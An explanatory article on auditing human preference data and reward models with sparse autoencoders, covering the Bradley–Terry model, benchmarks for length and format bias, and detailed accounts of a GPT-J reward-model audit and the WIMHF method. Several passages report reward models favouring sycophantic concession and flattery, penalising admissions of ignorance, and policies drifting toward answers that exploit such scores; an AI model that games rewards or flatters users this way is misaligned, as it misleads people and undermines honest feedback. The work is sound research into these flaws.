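# Auditing human preference datasets and reward models with sparse autoencoder features

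## Preference data, reward models and sparse autoencoders

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train the model towards answers like the ones they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each choice records which answer won but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, or it may only have been longer, better laid out or more flattering, and no one can find out which by reading hundreds of thousands of votes. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to recover the reasons with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that break a long list of numbers from inside a model into parts that people can name.

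### From votes to a reward model

Preference data consists of pairs, each with a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the winning answer. Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collects such pairs from its visitors. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a user types a prompt, two randomly assigned, anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Arena then shows the models' names. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a public release of about 136,000 Arena votes on 53 models, all from April to July 2025. In other datasets, a program or language model supplies the label instead of a person.

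A reward model (sometimes called a "preference model") learns to predict these labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) describes the usual design. An existing language model converts the prompt and one answer into a single vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the reward, a single score for that answer.

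A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these scores to choices. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would change no prediction, and a reward of 4.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer people chose. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in favor of the chosen answer and 1.31 for the same gap in favor of the other answer.

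This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for winning from accidental ones. If longer answers win more often, scoring longer answers higher lowers the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets, and reward models turned that mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. The reward model then scores answers written by the policy, the language model being tuned, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including padded ones. Some methods skip the separate reward model and tune the policy directly on the pairs, which still contain the imbalance.

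### Tests for a bias that someone has already named

Most of what researchers know about these biases comes from targeted tests, in which they name a suspect quality in advance and measure its effect. The easiest of these tests count features of the text. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, counted features such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, then split a benchmark by whether the better answer had more or less of each. The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. A smaller model, GRM, showed hardly any difference (89.9% against 89.3%).

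Difficulty can confound a split like that, because the pairs in which the shorter answer is better may also be harder, and that may be the real reason for the result. Rewriting answers avoids much of this problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase one quality while keeping the rest as close to constant as possible. The five qualities were length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. For example, the sycophantic answer to a question about the benefits of exercise opens by congratulating the user on the question. Because any rewrite leaves traces of its own, they had the model rewrite the changed answer to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per quality.

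Across all five qualities, the tested models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed most often on vagueness and jargon, in more than 50% of cases. They disagreed in only around 15% of cases on lists, because people liked lists too. When a reward model favours a surface quality, its human annotators may share that preference, and whether to remove it then depends on what the developer wants.

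Formatting has attracted the most work. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines format bias as a reward model's tendency to score the same content systematically differently when only its presentation changes, for instance from plain text to Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. The standard test for it is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues planted factual errors in good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled one model repeatedly until they had a correct and an incorrect attempt. They then produced every answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown.

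The right and wrong answers are each written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons, grouped into three splits. On the Easy split, the right answer has the richer style, so a reward model can pick it based on style alone. On Normal, both answers have the same style. On Hard, the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a correct sentence about quantum superposition received a reward of 4.48, the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" received 4.47, and a padded version of the wrong sentence received 4.66.

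Random guessing would score 50% on every split. The scores below show how much reward models can differ from that baseline and what can happen when someone tries to correct them.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | Shinoda and colleagues |
| FsfairX with a length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | Shinoda and colleagues |
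| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B after reweighting its training pairs | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | Wang and colleagues |

The length correction estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. It raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points but lowered it on Easy, and overall accuracy did not change. The corrected model favored short answers instead of long ones. A reward model that judged only content would score about the same on all three splits, so a gain on Hard is little evidence of improvement without the Easy score.

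RM-Bench is also narrow, and a repair might damage abilities that it does not cover. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a common check for this. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Questions in the ties domain, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a smaller spread among right answers than the margin between right and wrong. The best average in the 2025 results was 84.1%, though no model scored above 66.3% on precise instructions. The reweighting that raised Wang and colleagues' score on RM-Bench Hard by 14.2 points lowered their score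 on RewardBench 2 by 1.4 points.

All of these tests look for qualities listed in advance, so they cannot find a quality that annotators reward but no one thought to list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using sparse autoencoders, which need no hypotheses at the outset.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a vector and tries to rebuild it from a handful of parts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version that several of the reward-model studies adopted. Write x for the vector. An encoder subtracts a learned offset b and multiplies the result by a learned matrix E, which yields one number for each feature. There are many more features than there are numbers in x. The next step, TopK, keeps the k largest of these activities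 and sets all the others to zero. A decoder then multiplies each surviving activity by that feature's own direction, a column of a second learned matrix D, and adds up the results:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b, loss = ‖x − x̂‖².

Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. Older SAEs had no TopK step and instead penalised total activity, which had the side effect of pulling every activity towards zero.

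Here is an invented example with k = 2 that leaves out the offset. The input x is (2.1, 0.9, 1.2), and the encoder returns the activities 2.0, 0.1, 0, 1.0 and 0.3 for features 1 to 5. TopK keeps feature 1 at 2.0 and feature 4 at 1.0. If feature 1 has the direction (1, 0, 1) and feature 4 has (0, 1, −1), the decoder computes 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 1). The errors are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06.

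No one specifies what the features should represent. But because so few are active at once, training favours directions that each capture something that recurs across many texts, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the resulting features tend to match concepts people recognise. In the invented example, feature 1 might be active on numbered lists and feature 4 on apologies. Real SAEs are far larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. About 7% of its features were dead, meaning they no longer activated on any input. In their experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died.

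Thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model labels them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the usual procedure. The researcher collects texts on which a feature is active to different degrees and asks the model for a short description of the feature. The model then gets only this description and new text, and predicts where the feature will be active. The description's fidelity is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. An early version of the procedure, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), showed GPT-4 just five short fragments of text per feature. Typical descriptions, from *SparseRM* (2025), are "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

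These phrases are less reliable than they look. Gao and colleagues point to a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" would have scored well and still been wrong most of the time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem in a popular check called fuzzing. In this check, a language model sees a description and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. A rule that ignored the description and only counted the marks reached 96.9% balanced accuracy when given the number of marks on the false examples. Language models that read the description reached 83.8%. When passages were cut at random places, one scorer's predictions correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.33 with the right description and at 0.01 with a shuffled one.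 Descriptions therefore do carry information, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular description is right. This matters in an audit because a feature labelled "flattery" may respond to exclamation marks instead.

### Three places to attach one

What an SAE can reveal depends on the vectors it takes as input. One option is to use an embedding of each answer. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole text, so that similar texts get similar vectors. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* turns answer embeddings into features, then selects those that predict which answer people chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues train their SAE on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. This approach uses no reward model, so the findings are about the dataset and its annotators.

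Researchers can also apply an SAE to a reward model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a score. *SAFER* (2025) looks there for features whose activity differs sharply between chosen and rejected answers. The findings concern that particular reward model, and researchers can switch a feature off and see how the score changes, which they can't do with embeddings.

Sparse autoencoders can also be applied to the policy's activations. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* uses sparse features of a tuned language model to estimate the feedback the model learned, and compares this estimate with the feedback it actually received. The dataset and the training method both affect the tuned model, and the features alone do not show which of them caused a given effect.

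Both kinds of activations come as a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), while a preference label covers a whole answer, so each method needs a way to get one value per feature for the answer. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* takes each feature's highest activity in the text. Sun and colleagues average over tokens, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use only the final token. A single flattering sentence is easier to detect with a maximum than with an average, but a long answer has more chances to reach a high maximum, so length can again become a confound.

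### Four grades of evidence

A feature with a convincing description may still have nothing to do with how a reward model works, let alone with what the policy learns. Claims about features fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. The feature predicts human labels.
2. The feature predicts reward.
3. Removing the feature changes reward.
4. Acting on the feature changes a trained model.

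Although reward models learn from human labels, a quality can correlate with human choices and a reward model's choices in opposite directions. On their rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the five suspect qualities had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices, which suggests mild dislike, and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. An audit of the labels alone would have missed this difference, and an audit of the rewards alone could have led to the wrong conclusion that annotators liked these qualities.

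Both kinds of prediction can be confounded. Ablation is a more direct test, in which a feature is set to zero and the reward is computed again. Suppose the reward model in the invented example ends in a layer with the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward for the reconstruction (2, 1, 1) is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. Without the list feature, the reconstruction is (0, 1, −1) and the reward drops to 0.1. This drop shows that the reward depends on that direction, but the feature's description could still be wrong, because the direction may carry other things besides lists. It is also fairer to compare the ablated reward with the reward for the full reconstruction, since an imperfect SAE shifts the score slightly even when no feature is removed.

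Grade 4 requires another round of training. A researcher might relabel the pairs in which a feature determined the outcome and retrain the reward model, or train a policy on corrected rewards and examine what it writes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *BiasReducer* and report less padding and sycophancy in the policy's answers. Better benchmark scores for the reward model cannot replace this step, because Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup. They also found that performance can fall considerably when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, however well the reward model scores on their benchmark.

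## A first audit of a reward model: GPT-J trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) provided early evidence that removing a single feature can change a reward model's score. Riggs and Brinkmann took an open reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters (learned weights). They looked for the features that changed its score most, then wrote answers that exploited those features to earn undeserved reward. The study was a forum post, and the readers' objections below it are nearly as informative as the results.

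Riggs and Benjamin Wright had already tried the idea at a hackathon in October 2023, which the research group EleutherAI wrote up. They trained an SAE on one layer of a different reward model and removed the SAE's features one at a time. The features with the largest effects mostly lowered the reward, and some responded to politics, fighting or pregnancy, but nobody analysed them systematically. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models after RLHF rather than on reward models. They suspected that their sample texts, which were all film reviews, had skewed GPT-4's feature descriptions, which linked 13 of 50 features in an untuned model to opinions about films.

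### The data and the autoencoders

The preference pairs came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. For about 118,000 helpfulness pairs, the workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. For about 44,000 harmlessness pairs, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so training treats the other one as preferred. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

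Riggs and Brinkmann trained six SAEs on the reward model's residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. The SAEs covered layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 and had about 32,000 features each. The training text was 125 million tokens of web pages and conversations from Anthropic's data.

They used gated SAEs, a design from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) that corrects the shrunken activities of older SAEs. Suppose one feature with activity f has to reproduce the number 1, and the penalty on total activity has a weight of 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 0.5, half the correct value. A gated SAE calculates separately whether a feature is on and how strongly, and penalises only the on-off decision. Correcting the shrinkage matters for ablation because setting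 an understated activity to zero removes too little of what the model was using.

To choose pairs to study, Riggs and Brinkmann discarded the longest conversations, scored both answers in the remaining pairs, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, a little over 1% of the dataset. This sample could easily miss a quality that shifts the reward slightly in thousands of pairs, and they acknowledge that they would have missed many features that matter elsewhere.

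### Estimating every feature's effect at once

Write R(a) for an answer's reward when a feature has activity a. Ablating the feature changes the reward by

effect = R(0) − R(a).

Measuring this requires running the reward model on the text again for every feature. With 32,000 features per layer and thousands of answers, these runs take a lot of computation.

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced for comparing two similar prompts, replaces the extra runs with an estimate from calculus. A backward pass, the same computation that networks use in training, gives the slope of the reward with respect to every feature at once. If the reward followed a straight line, the effect of moving a feature from a to zero would be the slope times the distance:

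estimated effect = R′(a) × (0 − a).

Real reward models are not linear. In an invented example, a feature has an activity of 4 and the reward follows R(a) = 6 − 0.125a². Ablating the feature raises the reward from 4 to 6, so the true effect is +2. The slope at a = 4 is −1, so extrapolating linearly to a = 0 gives an estimate of +4, twice the true effect.

Integrated gradients, a version that takes more computation, averages the slope over several points on the way to zero. In this example, the slopes at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. They average −0.375, so the estimate becomes +1.5. Riggs and Brinkmann used four such steps.

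Tests on other models suggest that such estimates are good enough for a first search. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found attribution patching accurate for most SAE features in a language model with 70 million parameters. The method underestimated effects in the earliest layers, and integrated gradients corrected much of this error. It is less certain whether the same holds in a reward model a hundred times larger.

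Riggs and Brinkmann therefore used the estimates only to pick the 300 most important features out of 32,000. They then ablated those 300 one at a time and measured the actual change in reward, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000. Ablation removes false alarms from the 300, but it can't recover a feature that the estimate wrongly ranked too low to be included.

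Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways this happens. The first is saturation. When a component already has its full effect, the slope is close to zero, so the estimate is too, even if removing the component would change the output a great deal. The second is cancellation. A component can push the output up by one route and down by another, and a small error in either part can bring the estimated total close to zero. They suggest altering random groups of the low-ranked components to check how much the search has missed. Riggs and Brinkmann report no such check, so their list shows some of the features that mattered, without an estimate of how many it missed.

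### What lowered the reward and what raised it

Feature 11612 in layer 12 gave the clearest single result. It activated strongly (about 50) on "know" after "I don't", and more weakly on "say" and "of". In one pair, the answer people preferred contained "I don't know". Ablating the feature raised that answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's reward unchanged, because the feature was not active there. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this increase of 1.23 multiplies the preferred answer's odds of winning by 3.4.

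Riggs and Brinkmann then wrote their own prompts. In one, the intended answer was "I don't know", but the reward model scored it −7.19, lower than "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke. This penalty is a problem because it discourages a model from admitting ignorance. Movva and colleagues later found that preferences in the same dataset disfavor expressed uncertainty.

Bai and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022 without using an SAE, when they looked at the test questions on which their own 52-billion-parameter reward model was most confidently wrong. In all three of the worst cases, the model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors to a reply that apologised for not knowing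 and suggested a web search. Feature 11612 added a location in the network where part of the penalty for admitting ignorance arose, and a way to measure that part.

The reward model also gave repeated text lower rewards. Riggs and Brinkmann ran a broader test of this, with five questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four paraphrases. Ablating the repetition features had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the comparison answers. This is good evidence that the features respond to repetition, because ablating features that mattered for all text would have affected the comparison answers too.

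The reward model also penalized web addresses. Several features each responded to one fragment of an address, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com", and all of them lowered the reward. An answer with made-up addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Riggs and Brinkmann call this clear misalignment, though a developer would partly want a penalty for invented links. But these features responded to the form of an address, which is the same for useful and invented links.

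Adding "Thank you. No problem!" before and after a correct answer about France's capital raised its reward considerably. Riggs and Brinkmann traced this to four features, one of which was active only on the punctuation after "thank you". Conceding that the assistant had been wrong and the user right also raised an answer's reward a lot. Three features contributed, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right". The effect held for three other questions, including how many planets the solar system has. This is a form of sycophancy, and probably the finding a developer would most want to know about.

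These examples are not a fair sample of what the reward model had learned. Riggs and Brinkmann mention that many other features looked appropriate, such as ones for correct grammar and staying on topic, but their post hardly covers them.

### Where ablation failed to close the gap

If the named features fully explained a difference in reward between two answers, ablating them should make the difference disappear. It rarely did.

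| Quality | Effect on reward | Features ablated together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | 1 | Reward rose, but a gap remained |
| Repeated text | Lower | 2, then a few more | Three of four answers drew level in one example; a gap remained in the broader test |
| Web addresses | Lower | Up to 5 | A gap remained |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | 4 | The gap closed for only two of the altered answers |
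| "You're right" | Higher | 3 | Reward fell, but a gap remained |

Part of the shortfall may come from the SAEs, which can divide one quality among many features. The second repetition feature was active on punctuation after repeated text, and its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the first one's (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The two are related, since 0.14 is about nine times the typical value for two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, but a search for near-duplicates could easily miss the second. SAEs also leave some of the vector unexplained, and ablating named features cannot remove that part. In the much smaller model that Marks, Rager and colleagues studied, it was 1–15% of the variance.

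The comparison is also imperfect. Rewording an answer changes more than one of its qualities, and in the "I don't know" test some answers scored higher because they had punctuation. Riggs and Brinkmann admit that they do not know what change to the text would be equivalent to removing one feature. For a feature active on exclamation marks, the right comparison might be a full stop or no punctuation. A remaining gap therefore means that they explained only part of the reward difference, not necessarily that they misread the feature.

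A few features failed in a different way. Ablation had picked out some that were active on film titles and famous names, but adding such names to an answer did not change the reward as expected. Riggs suspected that these features belonged to a group for items in a list. Without the text edits, an audit would have reported that mentioning celebrities affects this model's reward.

### What the training data contained

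A commenter on Riggs and Brinkmann's post, nostalgebraist, searched Anthropic's training pairs for two of the penalised strings and counted the pairs in which only one answer contained the string.

| String | Only in the preferred answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the penalty these counts would justify. If the string were the only clue in a pair, the loss would be lowest with a penalty of ln(940/199) = 1.55 for a web address and ln(230/165) = 0.33 for "I don't know". The labels alone could therefore train a reward model to penalize web addresses heavily. They also explain why it would penalize "I don't know", but ablating feature 11612 shifts the reward by 1.23, almost four times what the labels would justify. This comparison is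 loose, because Riggs and Brinkmann chose their example from the answers that the ablation affected most, and other features may partly offset this one. Still, it suggests that the reward model learned to penalize something broader than the phrase, perhaps unhelpful answers in general.

The counts do not show that crowdworkers disliked links. Bai and colleagues had the impression that workers often preferred answers with links that did not work, because few workers checked facts. The counts and this impression can both be right if links were common in poor answers that lost for other reasons. The counts also pool the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and in the harmlessness pairs a link to dangerous material would count against an answer. Either way, the link would be a confound that the reward model had learned to penalise.

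More than a thousand pairs contain a web address in only one answer, and in 17% of them that answer was the preferred one. Nostalgebraist proposed studying the pairs in which a rule of thumb such as "the answer with a web address loses" gives the wrong prediction. The reward model might get these pairs wrong too. Other features might outweigh the penalty, or the penalising feature might stay inactive because it depends on more than the presence of a web address. Either of the last two explanations would make the reward model less crude than the invented prompts suggest.

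### Objections and replies

One reader asked whether anyone needed an SAE for this. A developer could read high-scoring answers, notice that many of them say "thank you", add the phrase to other answers and see whether their scores rise. The reader said that people at AI companies already do this and have found strong biases that way, such as the one towards length. Riggs conceded that the current method was unlikely to find every spurious feature in a large dataset, but argued that it could work better than just reading the answers when one scores suspiciously well. Researchers can then use features to form hypotheses and to notice when an edit has accidentally changed something else, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

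That second use is convincing, because the punctuation problem came up in the study itself. The reader has the better case on discovery, because Riggs and Brinkmann did not test plain reading against their method. Later studies have made more direct comparisons with methods that use no SAE. The string counts are mixed evidence, since a simple text search explained much of the penalty for web addresses, but nostalgebraist knew which strings to search for because the SAE had already revealed them.

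Another reader found the features very superficial and wondered whether the fault lay with SAEs, which can express only simple directions, or with preference learning. Riggs blamed the reward model, saying that its training data was inconsistent, that it separated preferred from rejected answers poorly, and that GPT-J was too small to have very complex features. Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same faults in the reward model behind ChatGPT. Training had also skipped the first 20,000 of roughly 156,000 pairs. On the remaining pairs, the preferred answer's reward exceeded the rejected answer's by 1.36 on average, compared with 1.04 over the whole set.

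The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured supports the complaint about the data. Model size is a weaker explanation, at least for "I don't know", because their reward model was more than seven times larger and made similar mistakes. They report nothing similar for the phrases about thanks and concession, and those effects may well be specific to this model.

Nostalgebraist also objected that the invented prompts were unlike anything in the training data. A reward model can score ordinary answers sensibly and still give absurd scores to strange ones. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the "Thank you" result. As far as Riggs knew, the assistant in the data replied "My pleasure" to a user's thanks but never thanked itself.

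This limits what the result shows about ordinary answers, but the result still matters because RLHF pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that no annotator saw. Bai and colleagues measured this drift. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a policy against one reward model and graded it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for tuning gave higher scores than the other. Riggs and Brinkmann did not train a policy, so they did not test whether one would learn to produce "Thank you. No problem!" Their invented answers were also under 100 tokens long and did not span several turns of conversation.

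The SAEs got worse towards the end of the network, so the audit was least informative about the layers closest to the final score. Features in the later layers were harder to interpret, and the layer 20 SAE left a large share of the variance unexplained. Every SAE depends on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that this may not hold in the late layers of a reward model. Since most of the features they found had no effect on reward, they proposed training future SAEs to reproduce differences in reward as well as the activation vectors.

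## What's In My Human Feedback: a method for describing a preference dataset

What's In My Human Feedback, or WIMHF, searches preference pairs for patterns like those nostalgebraist counted, but without starting from a list of strings. Movva and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. An SAE first finds how paired answers tend to differ. A language model then describes each difference, and a regression estimates how each one relates to which answer is preferred.

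WIMHF's design comes from a more general tool. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text embeddings to find what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. To test whether the tool could recover a known answer, they marked Wikipedia articles on any of five topics as positive and all others as negative. The tool correctly identified two topics, including episodes of *The Simpsons*, and came close on the other three. For example, it produced "New York State routes" when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States. Movva and colleagues did not run a similar test for WIMHF by planting preferences in answer pairs, so the evidence for WIMHF is less direct.

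Peng, Movva and colleagues, who also built the general tool, defend this use of SAEs in *Position* against a series of disappointing results elsewhere. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Write p for the prompt, A and B for the two answers, and y for the label, which is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The probability of a record in the dataset is then a product of three parts:

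P(p, A, B, y) = P(p) × P(A, B | p) × P(y | A, B, p).

The second part depends on how the developer produced the answers. It determines the measurable preferences, which are the qualities that differ between the two answers often enough for votes to show whether people prefer them. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, no number of votes can show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. The third part depends on the annotators and contains the expressed preferences, which are the qualities that predict which answer won.

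WIMHF can find the measurable preferences without labels, so a developer could check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to vote. Knowing which preferences are measurable also helps avoid misreading an audit that finds no preference about some quality, since the annotators may have been indifferent to it or the answers may never have differed in it.

### From two answers to a few signed features

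In an invented preference pair, a user asks for a good first houseplant. Answer A recommends a pothos and explains how to water it. Answer B says the choice depends on the light and asks about the user's home. The annotator picks A.

WIMHF computes an embedding of each answer with a model from OpenAI and subtracts one from the other. Real embeddings from this model have 1,536 numbers, but three will do here. If A's embedding is (0.5, 0.2, 0.7) and B's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.7), the difference is

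(0.5, 0.2, 0.7) − (0.1, 0.8, 0.7) = (0.4, −0.6, 0).

The third number, which might reflect the subject of houseplants, cancels out. For pairs of headlines, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* used the opposite order, running the SAE on each headline first and then subtracting the feature activations. An SAE trained that way has to use some of its features to represent what the headlines are about, while one trained on differences can use all of them to represent how two answers to the same prompt differ.

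Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset, with 32 features, about four of which are active on a given pair. The number varies because they used the method from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each input. With a batch of 100 pairs and an average of four features per pair, the SAE keeps the 400 largest activations, so one pair might have seven active features and another only two. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, so the result for one pair no longer depends on the others in its batch. The training loss is the sum of two reconstruction errors, one using only the first eight features and one using all 32. This pushes the first eight features to capture broad differences and the rest to capture finer ones.

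In most SAEs, an activity can't be negative. If such an SAE is trained on differences between answers, zero could mean that neither answer has the quality or that B has more of it. Movva and colleagues found that these SAEs learned many features twice, once for each answer, so they allowed negative activities. The quality is stronger in A when the activity is positive and stronger in B when it is negative. Suppose that feature 7 has an activity of −0.7 on the houseplant pair, feature 12 has +0.3, and all others are at zero. If feature 7 responds to clarifying questions, its activity should be negative, because B asked the question.

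Evidence on signed features from other settings is mixed. *AbsTopK* (2025) found that signed features did better than two standard designs across a set of tests on four language models, and that a single one could hold two opposite concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that they cut reconstruction error by 30–40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from real models. The case for signed features is stronger in WIMHF because a minus sign, which has no obvious meaning in a language model's activations, has a clear one here: swapping the two answers reverses the sign of every number in the difference. Movva and colleagues also put the answers in random order, so each quality is as likely to appear with a minus as with a plus.

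### Describing the features and testing the descriptions

To describe a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's activations and names the quality that sets answer A apart from answer B. If B discusses the environment in all five pairs and A never does, for example, the description should be a negation, "does not discuss the environment". Repeating this with different samples gives five candidate descriptions per feature.

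A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then receives a candidate description and 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active. For each pair, it outputs +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity here is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's signed activities. For the description "asks a clarifying question" and the houseplant pair, the model should output −1, which matches the sign of the feature's activity, −0.7. The candidate with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's description if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. This takes 32 × 5 × 300 = 48,000 judgments per dataset, regardless of the dataset's size.

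With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, which means the judgments account for 3% of the variance in the feature's activity. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset kept a description, and mean fidelity was 0.33, or 11% of the variance. That is low enough that many descriptions must miss much of what makes their features active, although even a perfect judge would score below 1 because it has only three possible answers while activities vary continuously.

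A result in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* shows what a poor description can cost. Let S(feature) be the gap in average outcome between texts on which a feature is active and all other texts. Let S(description) be the same gap between texts that fit the description and those that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the two gaps can differ by at most

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of two shares).

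Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. The two shares are the proportion of texts on which the feature is inactive and the proportion that do not fit the description.

In a hypothetical example, a feature has a gap of 0.20 and both shares are 90%. If precision and recall are 0.9, then δ = 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, and the description's gap is at least 0.09. If precision and recall are 0.8, δ rises to 0.22, which exceeds the feature's gap, so the description might predict nothing. WIMHF measures fidelity as a correlation, so the formula does not carry over directly, but a feature may still predict votes well while its description predicts them poorly.

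### From features to win rates

The last step relates each feature to the votes, one feature at a time:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ).

σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, z is the feature's activity and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. Movva and colleagues rescale z and ℓ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The regression estimates α, β and γ. An increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies A's odds of winning by e^β. The length term is optional, but without it features that mostly reflect length show up as preferences.

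Since β is hard to interpret, they also report a change in win rate. They drop the pairs on which the feature is inactive and replace z with 1 if the quality is stronger in A and 0 if it is stronger in B. They then refit the regression and predict each pair's outcome twice, once with the quality in A and once with it in B, keeping the length difference fixed. The change in win rate is the average gap between the two predictions.

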